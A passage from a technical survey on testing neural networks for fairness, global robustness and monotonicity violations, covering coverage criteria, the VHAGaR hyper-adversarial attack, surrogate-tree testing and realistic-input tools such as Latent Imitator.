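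Despite the method's name, Sun and colleagues use compass search here instead of solving constraints. Compass search needs no gradients. It tries steps in different directions and shortens them when none helps. They first hold one input at the centre of the region and move the other to make the outputs as different as possible. Then they hold the second input still and move the first, and keep alternating until the ratio stops rising.

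For one MNIST image, the largest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, and most ratios were below 2. Compass search found a ratio of 10.38, which is only a lower bound on the largest ratio in that region.

### Combinations of attribute values

One kind of coverage for tabular data requires no access to the neurons. For every pair of features, combinatorial testing requires each combination of their values to appear in at least one test. With ten features of five values each, there are 9,765,625 possible records but only 1,125 such combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen tests can cover them all.

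In fairness testing, the tester takes the unprotected features from each of these records and runs them with every protected value. The same rule can apply to changes in the protected attributes. Tests that cover every joint change of two attributes would expose the combined discrimination by race and country that Galhotra and colleagues found with Themis. They could still miss discrimination that depends on three features together, or that affects only part of a range. For example, if the loan tester divides incomes into bands of 20 and picks 35 to represent the band from 20 to 40, the tests cover the band but find no discrimination.

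*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) applies the combinatorial idea to neurons instead of attributes. Its 550 guided tests covered 31% of the required combinations and exposed 483 unexpected behaviours.

### Does coverage track fault finding?

Early studies argued for coverage criteria by reporting how many adversarial examples they helped to find. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space these criteria divide up. A search aimed at adversarial examples would therefore find them whether or not it raised coverage. The results for Sign-Sign coverage fit this explanation. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, where the solver also minimised the distance between the two images, at least 5.8% of the pairs were adversarial. In the concolic experiments, the same criterion on the same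 dataset produced 0.02%, although the networks and starting inputs also differed.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested directly whether attacks succeed more often in test sets with higher neuron coverage. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that evens out the activations within each layer and so switches on more neurons. By varying the term's settings, they generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that classify digits or small photographs or steer a car. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, as 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative.

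This is partly expected, because splitting a search between two goals leaves less effort for each. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements when it pursued coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and that neuron coverage may still have uses, but they warn against maximising it when generating tests.

Criteria defined on pairs have the same problem. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between Sign-Sign coverage and the share of adversarial images was $-0.54$, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images.

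Coverage-guided search may find different faults from gradient-based search, even if it finds fewer. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that retraining networks using gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. This is a reason to run both kinds of search, but it doesn't make the coverage percentage a measure of test quality.

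Neural Coverage, proposed in 2023 as a better measure, uses the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs, and its proponents report that it outperforms earlier criteria. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and $-10$, the variance is 100, but adding tests with values 5 and $-5$ reduces it to 62.5. The proponents address this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues saw it fall by up to 10.42% when they changed the order. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

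Recent studies still do not support treating coverage as a sign of quality. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness. According to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), Sign-Value and Value-Value coverage fall as networks get deeper, so the same percentage can mean different things for two networks. *FuzzInsight* (2026) compares criteria for guiding a search and finds that they all lead to broadly similar coverage. Measures based on a network's internal representation of an input ran about 8.7 times faster than neuron coverage.

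These studies mostly concern image classifiers and adversarial examples, so they are only indirect evidence about discriminatory pairs. The swapping argument is a more direct objection to using neuron coverage to find such pairs, because it applies to any relational property.

### When full coverage is a proof

Tests that cover every feasible pair of regions can still miss a violation. In the loan network, testing both sexes at incomes of 10, 35 and 60 covers all three feasible pairs, but the bank treats both applicants alike each time, so the tests find no violation.

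An exact check considers every income in each region. Both scores are linear functions of the income $i$ there, so the comparison is simple:

| Income | Score for $s = 0$ | Score for $s = 1$ | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | $-5$ | $i - 45$ | both refused |
| 20 to 40 | $i - 25$ | $2i - 65$ | different from 25 to just under 32.5 |
| 40 to 100 | $i - 25$ | $i - 25$ | always the same |

This check proves that no violation exists below 20 or above 40, and it finds all the violations in between. If such a check covers every feasible pair of regions and finds no violation, the property holds. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) prove this for individual discrimination in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, provided that the solver encodes the network, its decision rule and the input domain exactly.

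## Searching for violations of global robustness and monotonicity

An image classifier has far too many pairs of linear regions to check them all, so testers have to search for violations. An ordinary adversarial attack starts from a given image, but a violation of global robustness can occur at any image in the input domain, so testers must search over both the base input and its perturbation.

Running an ordinary attack on every image in a dataset tests only those base inputs. A search can also vary the base input, but the inputs that are easiest to misclassify lie near a decision boundary, and the confidence threshold is meant to exclude them. The search therefore has to find an input that the network classifies confidently but for which a permitted perturbation still changes the predicted class.

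### From a threshold to a maximum

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen want the smallest confidence $\delta$ at which a classifier is globally robust for a class $c$. Computing it directly means checking a statement about all inputs for each candidate $\delta$, which standard optimisation solvers can't handle. They therefore look for the highest confidence at which a violation exists:

$$\max \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \exists x, p : \ \mathcal{C}(x, c) \ge \delta \ \wedge\ \mathcal{C}(x^{p}, c) \le 0 .$$

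Here $p$ is a permitted amount of perturbation, such as a brightness level, and $x^p$ is the input after that perturbation. The two answers differ only by the smallest step between numbers the computer can represent.

Every violating pair gives a lower bound on the threshold for robustness. For example, suppose the perturbation in the loan network changes the applicant's sex $s$ from 0 to 1. At an income of 30, the bank approves the applicant with $s = 0$, whose score is 5, and refuses the one with $s = 1$, so the threshold must be above 5. At an income of 32, the scores are 7 and $-1$, so it must be above 7. The exact threshold is 7.5, because anyone with $s = 0$ and a score of at least 7.5 has an income of at least 32.5, and the bank approves both sexes at those incomes.

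### The hyper-adversarial attack step by step

VHAGaR, the verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built, searches for such pairs with what they call a hyper-adversarial attack. For an original class $c$ and a target class $t$, it goes through these steps:

1. **Collect starting inputs.** It takes a dataset of images, adds the same number of random images, and keeps those that the network puts in class $c$. It sorts them by confidence and picks 10,000 at even intervals in the ranking.
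2. **Create the variables.** Each starting input $x_i$ gets an offset $\tilde{x}_i$, which moves the base input, and a perturbation amount $p_i$. The search changes both at once.
3. **Maximise the loss.** Writing $u_i = x_i + \tilde{x}_i$ for the moved input, it uses projected gradient descent to maximise

$$\sum_i \Big[\, \mathcal{C}(u_i, c) + \lambda_i \min\big(\mathcal{C}(u_i^{p_i}, t),\ \tau\big) \Big].$$

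4. **Keep the violations.** It keeps each $u_i$ that the network still puts in class $c$ and whose perturbed version it puts in class $t$.
5. **Read off the bound.** The highest confidence among these inputs is the lower bound. If there are none, the bound is zero.

The first term of the loss raises the network's confidence in the original class before the perturbation. The second pushes the perturbed input into the target class. The second term is capped at a small positive number $\tau$, so making the misclassification more confident than necessary does not improve the loss. One success among the 10,000 inputs would be enough, but the loss rewards misclassification for all of them because that is easier to optimise.

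The weight $\lambda_i$ changes during the search. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_0\, \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{C}(u_i, c)\|}{\|\nabla \min(\mathcal{C}(u_i^{p_i}, t), \tau)\|}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1.01 .$$

This makes the pull towards misclassification 1% stronger than the pull towards confidence, however steep the network is at either input.

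A fixed weight can fail, as it does on the loan network. For an applicant with $s = 0$ and an income between 20 and 40, each extra thousand dollars raises the score by 1 and lowers the partner's confidence of refusal, $65 - 2i$, by 2. With a fixed weight of 0.4, the total slope is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the search keeps raising the income. Above 40 the slope is 0.6, and the search ends at an income of 100, where the bank approves both applicants.

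The adaptive weight is 0.505 between 20 and 40 and 1.01 above 40. The total slope is $-0.01$ in both ranges, so the income falls until the bank refuses the partner. Once the confidence of that refusal exceeds $\tau$, the second term stops changing and the first term raises the income again. The search settles just below 32.5, whether it starts from an approved applicant above or below that income. With one feature, the two goals conflict completely. An image has hundreds of pixels, so the search can more easily raise one confidence without losing much of the other.

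The starting inputs have different confidences because inputs that start close to the answer converge fastest, and nobody knows the answer in advance. In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's example, six inputs start with confidences from 1 to 6 and all end at 2, the exact answer for that small network. But the real attack spaces its inputs evenly by confidence rank, so few starting points fall in a range of confidence that few images reach.

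VHAGaR passes the lower bound to a mixed-integer programming solver, which can then ignore every input pair with a lower confidence. The solver works with two copies of the network and also computes an upper bound, so a user can stop it at any time and know that the answer lies between the two bounds.

### How much the attack adds

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons that classify digits from MNIST, clothing from Fashion-MNIST, or objects in small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The perturbations were changes in brightness or contrast, small changes to every pixel, a black square, a patch of altered pixels, translation and rotation. Each run covered one original class and one target class, with a limit of three hours.

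The paper compares VHAGaR with Marabou, an established verifier that can check one threshold at a time, which was extended with a binary search over thresholds. The mean gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times faster, and its lower bounds were 6.5 times as high. In every experiment reported, Marabou's average upper bound was above the highest confidence the network can reach, so its upper bounds ruled out little or nothing.

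They also compared VHAGaR with two ways of sampling base inputs. Dataset sampling examined 70,000 images and reported the highest confidence at which a perturbation succeeded. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high. Random sampling drew 70,000 images from a Gaussian distribution and reported the average over them instead of the maximum. VHAGaR's bounds were 25.6 times as high, but this ratio is hard to interpret because an average would stay low even if one image revealed a violation at high confidence.

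Both ratios describe the whole VHAGaR system, including up to three hours of solving. VHAGaR took 115.9 times as long as the sampling methods. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring the attack alone, because it records VHAGaR's first useful lower bound. The table compares these bounds with the results of dataset sampling on two MNIST networks. Values are percentages of the highest confidence the network can give a class, averaged over classes.

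| Network and perturbation | Dataset sampling | VHAGaR's first bound | VHAGaR's final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, brightness raised by up to 1 | 17 | 39 | 48 |
| 100 neurons, brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 550 neurons, brightness raised by up to 1 | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| 550 neurons, black 3×3 square near the centre | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 550 neurons, altered patch of up to 3×3 near the centre | 6 | 6 | 13 |

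The first bounds appeared after 3 to 42 seconds and ranged from no better than those from dataset sampling to roughly seven times as high. Moving the base inputs therefore found violations at much higher confidence in four of the five cases, though the solver may already have improved some of these bounds.

Without the attack, VHAGaR reached the same final bounds in this experiment but took 1.7 times as long. Its first lower bound took 6.7 times as long to find and was lower by a factor of 1.2. Also removing the constraints that link neurons in the two copies of the network made the system 78.6 times slower than the full version, so most of VHAGaR's speed came from those constraints.

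The bounds can also show which errors are easiest to cause. On the network with 550 neurons, a black 5×5 square can turn a "5" into a "4" only if the network's confidence in the "5" is at most 2, but it can turn a "5" into a "0" at confidences up to 13. Shifting the image by one to three pixels in each direction succeeds at up to 93% of the highest possible confidence. No images in the dataset reach more than about 30%, so the inputs that give the 93% bound differ from all of them. VHAGaR may use any image as the base input, including noise.

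### Pairs that bound the Lipschitz constant

A violating pair at a given radius also limits how gently the network's outputs can vary. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that certifies classifications using the difference between two class scores. For classes $i$ and $j$, it computes a number $L_{i,j}$ such that

$$\frac{\big|\,(N(v)_j - N(v)_i) - (N(u)_j - N(u)_i)\,\big|}{\|v - u\|} \le L_{i,j} \quad \text{for all } u \ne v .$$

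If the score of class $i$ exceeds that of class $j$ by more than $L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon$ at some input, no change of size $\varepsilon$ to that input can raise the score of $j above that of $i$. The program computes the values $L_{i,j}$ once for each network and can then certify any output with little computation.

The certifier's $L_{i,j}$ must be guaranteed to be large enough, so it may be larger than necessary. Search gives a lower bound, because the smallest valid $L_{i,j}$ is at least as large as the left-hand side for any pair. The compass search described in the previous section increased the same kind of ratio.

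VHAGaR's results give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants $L_{i,j}$. If the lead of one class over another falls from $\delta$ to zero over a distance $\varepsilon$, the ratio is at least $\delta / \varepsilon$. For the MNIST network with 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05, the average lower bound on confidence was about 1.9 (57% of a highest confidence of 3.3), so some $L_{i,j}$ must be at least about 38. With changes of up to 0.1, the bound on confidence rises to about 2.6, but the ratio falls to 26. Smaller perturbations can give better bounds on the Lipschitz constant because a steep part of the network may extend over only a short distance.

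For a ReLU network on a box-shaped domain, a tester can search over single inputs instead of pairs, computing the gradient of the score difference at each input and keeping the largest. This works because the average slope between two inputs is never greater than the steepest slope on the line between them, so the exact constant is the steepest slope in any linear region. Gradient search still has the same difficulty as before, because the slope is constant within each region.

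A function with a high Lipschitz constant can still change little between inputs within a given $\varepsilon$ of each other. Suppose a function rises with slope 10 over an interval of width 0.01 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant of 10 allows a change of up to 0.5 between inputs 0.05 apart, but the largest actual change is 0.1.

### Closing in on the largest output change

The largest output change for a fixed $\varepsilon$ also lies between what an attack can find and what a verifier can prove. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) improves the upper side. A basic two-copy network links the copies only at the inputs and outputs. The interleaving version adds variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron. If a neuron receives $y$ in one copy and $y + \Delta y$ in the other, its outputs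 differ by

$$\Delta x = \mathrm{ReLU}(y + \Delta y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y),$$

and this is never larger in size than $\Delta y$.

The difference variable gives a tighter bound in the earlier one-dimensional example, $f(x) = 10 \cdot \max(0, x - 0.9)$ with inputs at most 0.05 apart. If a verifier bounds the two outputs separately, each lies between 0 and 1, which only shows that they differ by at most 1. With the difference variable, the verifier can use the fact that the two values entering the ReLU differ by at most 0.05. The values leaving it then also differ by at most 0.05, so the outputs differ by at most 0.5.

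An attack gives a lower bound on the largest change in output. If it finds the pair 0.87 and 0.92, whose outputs differ by 0.2, the largest change is between 0.2 and the upper bound of 0.5. That doesn't settle whether the outputs always differ by at most 0.4. The pair 0.95 and 1 gives a difference of exactly 0.5, which refutes that property and shows that the upper bound can't be lowered. If a wide gap remains between the bounds for a larger network, the attack may have missed the worst pair or the verifier's approximation may have been too loose.

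The tester may not need the exact maximum. The verifier that Fukuda and colleagues presented in 2026 checks only whether the change can exceed a given $\delta$.

### Global estimates from local checks

Some methods fix the base inputs and summarise the network's behaviour around them. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) measures distance by the number of pixels that change. An image's maximum safe radius is the largest n for which no change to n or fewer pixels alters its predicted class. The paper defines global robustness as the average of this radius over a test set.

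The tool that later work calls DeepTRE looks at all sets of one pixel, then all sets of two, and so on. For each set, it tries a grid of pixel values and records the largest fall in the network's confidence in the original class. If the most damaging change leaves the class the same, the tool raises the lower bound on the radius. It gets an upper bound by combining damaging changes until the class changes, which produces a violating pair. Single pixels in 20 MNIST images already require 15,680 separate optimisation problems, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the sets. The tool runs these problems in parallel on a graphics processor.

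The lower bound has a weakness when there are more than two classes, because the published check examines only the change that lowers the original class's confidence most. Suppose one change leaves the original class with a confidence of 0.40 and two others with 0.35 and 0.25, while another change leaves them with 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The check would examine only the first change, which doesn't alter the decision, and miss the second, which does.

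An average over a test set also measures something different from global robustness as defined earlier. If nine images each tolerate 11 changed pixels and the tenth tolerates none, the average radius is 9.9, but the tenth image still belongs to a violating pair if the network classifies it confidently. The dataset sampling in the VHAGaR experiments adapts the idea behind DeepTRE but takes a maximum instead of an average. It still found much lower confidences than VHAGaR.

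In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) generate their base inputs with a program that draws realistic handwritten characters. For each character, they estimate the share of points within a given radius that the network puts in a different class. Their global measure $R(t)$ is the probability that this share is at most $t$ for a newly drawn character.

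The share can be so small that ordinary sampling never finds a violation. Li and colleagues therefore use multilevel splitting, which approaches rare violations in stages:

1. It samples points around the character and computes a margin for each, the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. A positive margin is a violation.
2. It keeps the tenth of the points with the highest margins.
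3. It makes changed copies of them until it has as many points as before, all with margins above the new minimum.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the minimum reaches zero.

Each round makes the event about ten times rarer, so after ten rounds it covers about $10^{-10}$ of the points. Ordinary sampling would need around ten billion points to find one such violation. Splitting starts each round with 200 points, although it also runs the network on the changed copies.

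Splitting is still too slow to apply to every character. The combined method, ACE, uses it on a small subset and predicts the share of violations for the rest from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the margins of ordinary samples. If the margins followed a normal distribution, this share would be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $-\mu/\sigma$. For $\mu = -6$ and $\sigma = 1$, this probability is about $10^{-9}$. ACE then fits a line that corrects these predictions to match the splitting results.

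Li and colleagues compared three methods on a network that recognises handwritten characters and repeated each test 30 times. The table gives the estimates of $R(t)$, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Characters examined | Time | $t = 10^{-5}$ | $t = 10^{-10}$ | $t = 10^{-15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | no violation found | no violation found |
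| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| ACE | 800, of which 60 with splitting | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

ACE's results varied least between repetitions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of accuracy because they regard all three methods as unbiased. However, the two averages in the last column differ by 2.9 percentage points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference over 30 repetitions. The fitted line may therefore introduce a small bias, which would not show up in the spread of the results.

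According to ACE, the share of violations is above $10^{-15}$ for about 26% of the characters. Violations this rare hardly matter if perturbations are random, but an attacker who follows gradients may find them quickly. A character below the threshold can still have a violating partner.

### Testing monotonicity with a surrogate

A tester with access to gradients can find a violation of monotonicity in a neural network's numerical score by searching for a single input where the slope of the score in feature $j$ is negative. Raising that feature slightly then lowers the score, so the original and changed inputs form a violating pair. Conversely, the average slope between the members of any violating pair is negative, so the slope must be negative somewhere between them.

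This method doesn't work if the tester sees only the model's decisions, because the slope of these decisions is zero almost everywhere. Sharma and Wehrheim's *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* introduces a method that needs only the model's predicted classes. Like the symbolic generation of discriminatory inputs, it uses a decision tree as a surrogate, but this tree approximates the model over the whole input domain.

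1. **Learn.** It runs the model on a set of inputs, 90% of them random and 10% from the training data, and trains a decision tree on the answers.
2. **Solve.** It writes two copies of the tree as logical formulas and adds the condition that the pair violates monotonicity. Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, then looks for such a pair.
3. **Vary.** From each pair, it derives others by forbidding the feature values that Z3 has just returned, or by reversing conditions on the pair's paths through the tree.
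4. **Check.** It runs the real model on all these pairs and stops if one is a violation.
5. **Retrain.** Otherwise it adds the inputs on which the tree and the model disagreed to the training set, and learns a new tree.

In their example, a tree predicts the size of a bank loan from the applicant's income and the duration of their current contract. With an income of 30,000 dollars, a contract duration of 9 gives a high loan and a duration of 10 gives a medium one. Z3 finds this pair immediately. By forbidding the value 9, the method gets a similar pair with 8, then one with 7. Reversing conditions in the tree instead gives pairs in other branches.

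A pair that violates monotonicity on the tree is only a candidate, because the tree's predictions may differ from the model's. The method checks each candidate on the model before reporting it, so every violation it reports is real. If Z3 proves that the tree is monotone, the search ends without finding a violation, although the model may still violate the property.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of model on ten datasets and compared their method with two others, allowing about 1,000 pairs each. They tested monotonicity for groups of features, so a pair could raise several features at once while the rest stayed equal. Property-based testing generated pairs with a standard tool that tests a stated property on many inputs. Adaptive random testing generated random candidates and chose the one furthest from all earlier tests. This requires a distance between pairs, which they defined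 as

$$\frac{\big|\, \|x - x'\| - \|z - z'\| \,\big|}{2} + \frac{\|m_{x,x'} - m_{z,z'}\|}{2},$$

where $m_{x,x'}$ is the midpoint of $x$ and $x'$. Two pairs are far apart if their members are separated by very different distances or if the pairs lie in different parts of the input space.

| Models tested | Surrogate method | Adaptive random testing | Property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 models | 68 | 58 | 42 |
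| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 LightGBM models, trained to be monotone | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of the models in which each method found a violation. The LightGBM results are the clearest evidence for solving on a surrogate, because these models had very few violating pairs and random choice found none. The surrogate method was also the fastest on every model, even including the time to train the trees. It needed the fewest test pairs too, but that count leaves out the queries that produced the first tree's training data. The count also includes zero failed attempts when the first tree is monotone and the search stops immediately, which happened for 7 of the 90 models.

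The trees usually needed little or no retraining. For the neural networks, the first tree led to a violation on five datasets. Three more datasets needed an average of 1, 6 and 10 rounds of retraining, respectively. On the remaining two, ERA and ESL, the method found no violation in the network.

Those two datasets also account for all nine models in which another method found a violation and the surrogate method did not. The models had low accuracy, below 0.62 on both datasets and below 0.3 on ERA. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the trees imitated the models poorly because the two generalised differently on this data. Together, the three methods found violations in 77 of the 90 models, so even the best method missed at least 9 models that were not monotone.

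## When a violating pair shows a real defect

A violating pair refutes the property as the tester wrote it, but it may not reveal a fault that affects anyone. If the network assesses a bank's applicants, for example, one of the two applicants in the pair may be impossible, or so unusual that no one like that will ever apply. The pair may also compare the wrong two people. When a search finds 100,000 pairs, they may all have the same cause.

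### Valid inputs

Search algorithms work on lists of numbers, and many lists don't describe any possible application. Several things can go wrong:

- A value can lie outside its range. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, warn that search tools may produce cases such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, avoid this by using only values within the range of the training data, such as ages from 17 to 90.
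- A whole-number feature can get a fraction, such as 1.4 children.
- More than one category can be active. Networks often represent a category, such as type of employment, with one input per option and set exactly one of them to 1. A gradient step can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.6, 0.5, 0). A tester who switches "female" on must also switch "male" off.
- Scaling can hide invalid values. If ages from 17 to 90 become numbers between 0 and 1, one year is about 0.014, so a search that moves in steps of 0.01 mostly produces fractional ages.

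The tester should therefore translate each pair back into two ordinary records, round and check the values, encode the records exactly as the bank does, and run the network again. Rounding can remove the violation. Suppose the loan form records income only in multiples of 20. The loan network treats the sexes differently at an income of 30, but at 20 it refuses both applicants and at 40 it approves both. The network violates the property if income can be any number from 0 to 100, but not if it must be a value that an applicant can enter.

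Huang and colleagues require both inputs in a pair to be valid, but their basic input domain allows any combination of valid values, so a 17-year-old with a doctorate would count as valid.

### Realistic inputs and Latent Imitator

To avoid such unlikely combinations, Xiao and colleagues search among records that resemble real ones. Their tool, Latent Imitator, uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a record, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these records from real ones. Through this training, the generator learns which values tend to occur together.

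The possible lists of random numbers form the generator's latent space. Small moves there usually produce small changes in the record, and the record should stay plausible. Latent Imitator searches this space as follows:

1. It draws a million random latent vectors, generates a record from each, and runs the network under test on the records.
2. It keeps the vectors whose records the network classifies with a score above 0.7, and balances the two classes at 50,000 examples each.
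3. It fits a flat boundary $w \cdot z + b = 0$ between the classes, where $z$ is a latent vector and $w$ has length 1. This is a rough copy of the network's decision boundary.
4. It moves each of the million vectors straight to this boundary, and also takes a point on either side:

$$z_0 = z - (w \cdot z + b)\,w, \qquad z_{\pm} = z_0 \pm 0.3\,w .$$

5. It generates records from these three points, changes the protected attribute in each, and stops at the first one whose decision changes.

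Records close to the decision boundary are promising because a small influence of the protected attribute is enough to change the decision. The extra points on either side of the fitted flat boundary help because the real boundary is curved and may lie slightly to one side of it. On Census Income, Latent Imitator found an average of 8,418 discriminatory inputs with a randomly placed boundary and 56,637 with the fitted one. Adding the extra points raised the average to about 122,000. The method needs the network's predictions and scores but no gradients.

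Xiao and colleagues measured the naturalness of a set of discriminatory inputs by comparing it with the original dataset. Half of the score reflects how closely the distributions of individual features match, and half reflects how closely the relationships between pairs of features match. A score of 100% means that the two sets match on both.

The table gives their results for a six-layer network trained on Census Income, with gender as the protected attribute and a one-hour limit per tool.

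| Tool | Discriminatory inputs found | Found per second | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | 3,484 | 1.1 | 50.5% |
| Symbolic generation | 1,806 | 0.5 | 43.2% |
| ADF | 11,540 | 3.2 | 63.8% |
| EIDIG | 12,503 | 3.5 | 63.5% |
| NeuronFair | 12,791 | 3.6 | 63.9% |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 39.1 | 41.2% |
| Latent Imitator | 86,065 | 41.7 | 81.0% |

Xiao and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, Latent Imitator found 9.42 times as many discriminatory inputs as the other tools, was 8.71 times as fast, and scored 19.65 percentage points higher on naturalness. Its lead over the best competitor can be much smaller. In the table, it was only 7% faster than ExpGA. Based on the figures, ExpGA appears to have stopped after about 17 minutes and Latent Imitator after about 34, which explains most of the difference in how many discriminatory inputs they found. Training Latent Imitator's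 generator took 13 minutes on average.

The naturalness score measures a whole set of records, so it can't show that any single record is realistic. A few impossible people in a set of thousands would hardly change it. The score can also be low when every record is realistic. Suppose real incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The loan network discriminates only against people with incomes between 25 and 32.5, so even if a tool found exactly these people, their income distribution would score only 32.5%. The score also covers only the generated records, not their partners. Latent Imitator makes each partner by changing the protected attribute directly instead of using the generator, so the partner may be an impossible person.

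Retraining gives more direct evidence that realistic inputs matter. Xiao and colleagues retrained the Census network on equally large samples from each tool, then measured how often changing the race in an original record changed the network's decision. The rate fell from 16.3% before retraining to 13.1% with NeuronFair's inputs and 8.6% with Latent Imitator's. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

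### Husbands, wives and the right comparison

The Census Income dataset has a feature for family relationship, and one of its values is "husband". If a tester takes a married man's record and changes only the sex, the second record in the pair describes a female husband. The network probably saw hardly any such records in training, so a different prediction may be weak evidence of how it treats married women.

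*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore also changes features that depend on the protected attribute, so "husband" becomes "wife". One of its test programs decides whether to hire an applicant based on their years of experience $y$ and the rank $r$ of their college, where lower is better. It hires the applicant if $r \le 5$ or $y - r > -5$. The program never reads the applicant's ethnicity, so changing ethnicity alone cannot change the decision. But in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group raises $r$ by 5, which can turn a hire into a rejection.

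An applicant from outside this group with 12 years of experience and a college rank of 15 gets the job, because $12 - 15 = -3$. If we change only the ethnicity, the decision stays the same. If we also change the college rank to 20, the difference becomes $-8$ and the program rejects the applicant. Changing the protected attribute alone can never reveal a violation in this program. By changing the dependent attribute as well, Akash and colleagues found 2,250 discriminatory pairs among 30,000 simulated applicants.

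They could do this because they knew how the features were related. For neural networks, they took discriminatory pairs from Themis, ExpGA and Latent Imitator, which change only protected attributes. They acknowledge that a tester can't verify whether the changed records are valid for such models.

Du and Chen try to learn the relationships between features from data. Their method, CausalFT, fits a causal graph to the training data and picks the feature that the protected attribute affects most strongly. For gender in Census Income, that feature is family relationship. The two inputs in a pair may differ in both the protected attribute and the chosen feature, and the search changes only the other features.

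Du and Chen's CausalFT doesn't settle what to do about the female husband, because it returns to the strict definition at the end. If the members of a pair still differ in both features, CausalFT looks for a real record that differs from one of them only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision. If it finds none, it discards the pair. The causal graph therefore affects where the tool searches, but the records in a final pair still differ in sex and share the value "husband".

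Du and Chen tested CausalFT with six existing search tools and report that it revealed more unfairness in 93% of 1,296 comparisons, using three measures. But their counts are hard to reconcile with the repair rule. German Credit has 1,000 records, of which 300 are available for the search. If each pair contains one of these records and a copy with the other sex, there can be at most 600 distinct discriminatory inputs. One of the reported rates corresponds to about 3,310, so the matching was presumably looser than the paper describes.

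A good reason to change protected attributes alone is that the test then needs no causal model, and such models are uncertain. For gender in Census Income, a correlation-based method picked the type of employer instead of the family relationship. Simple checks for dependence can also miss a strong link. Xiao and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.09 in the Census data and concluded that protected attributes were not significantly correlated with others. But if gender were perfectly correlated with one of the 12 other features and unrelated to the rest, the average would be only about 0.08.

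Rules about which combinations are possible can also build in discrimination. For this reason, Du and Chen impose no rule that involves the protected attribute. Their example is a very young graduate, whom a rule about age and education might exclude. Such rules can also leave people untested. If a tester declares female husbands and male wives invalid but still changes only sex to form each pair, no husband or wife can be in a valid pair, so the test covers neither group.

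The strict definition is also easier to verify, because both copies in a two-copy network can share the same unprotected features. A fixed replacement, such as changing "husband" to "wife", would be easy to add. But if sex affects income only on average, the partner input has no single correct income, and the tester has to choose one.

Changing only an applicant's sex tests whether the network uses sex directly. To capture the influence of sex through other features, the tester must also change the features that depend on it. For example, if the decision changes when a male applicant listed as "husband" is changed to female, the tester can repeat the comparison with "husband" also changed to "wife". A decision that changes both times is much better evidence of how the network treats real applicants.

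An image classifier has no separate input for a protected attribute such as sex, so a tester can't change that attribute alone. To test a classifier that detects smiles, Xiao and colleagues moved each latent vector across a second boundary, which separates men from women. In about 5,000 of 50,000 tests, the classifier gave different answers for the faces generated before and after the move, and it tended to predict a smile for the woman. The move may also change other features that are related to sex in the training images. If it changes the expression, both answers could be correct.

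### What a count of pairs measures

The loan network's discriminatory range, from 25 to just under 32.5, contains 8 pairs if the bank records income in whole thousands and 7,500 if it records income in whole dollars. The network and its fault are the same in both cases, so the raw count mostly reflects how finely the form divides income. Du and Chen count both members of a pair, so their method would double both figures.

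A rate is less sensitive to this. The share of all possible incomes that are discriminatory is 7.9% in whole thousands and 7.5% in whole dollars. However, a rate depends on which inputs the tester includes. Xiao and colleagues measured it both for random inputs and for the records in each dataset:

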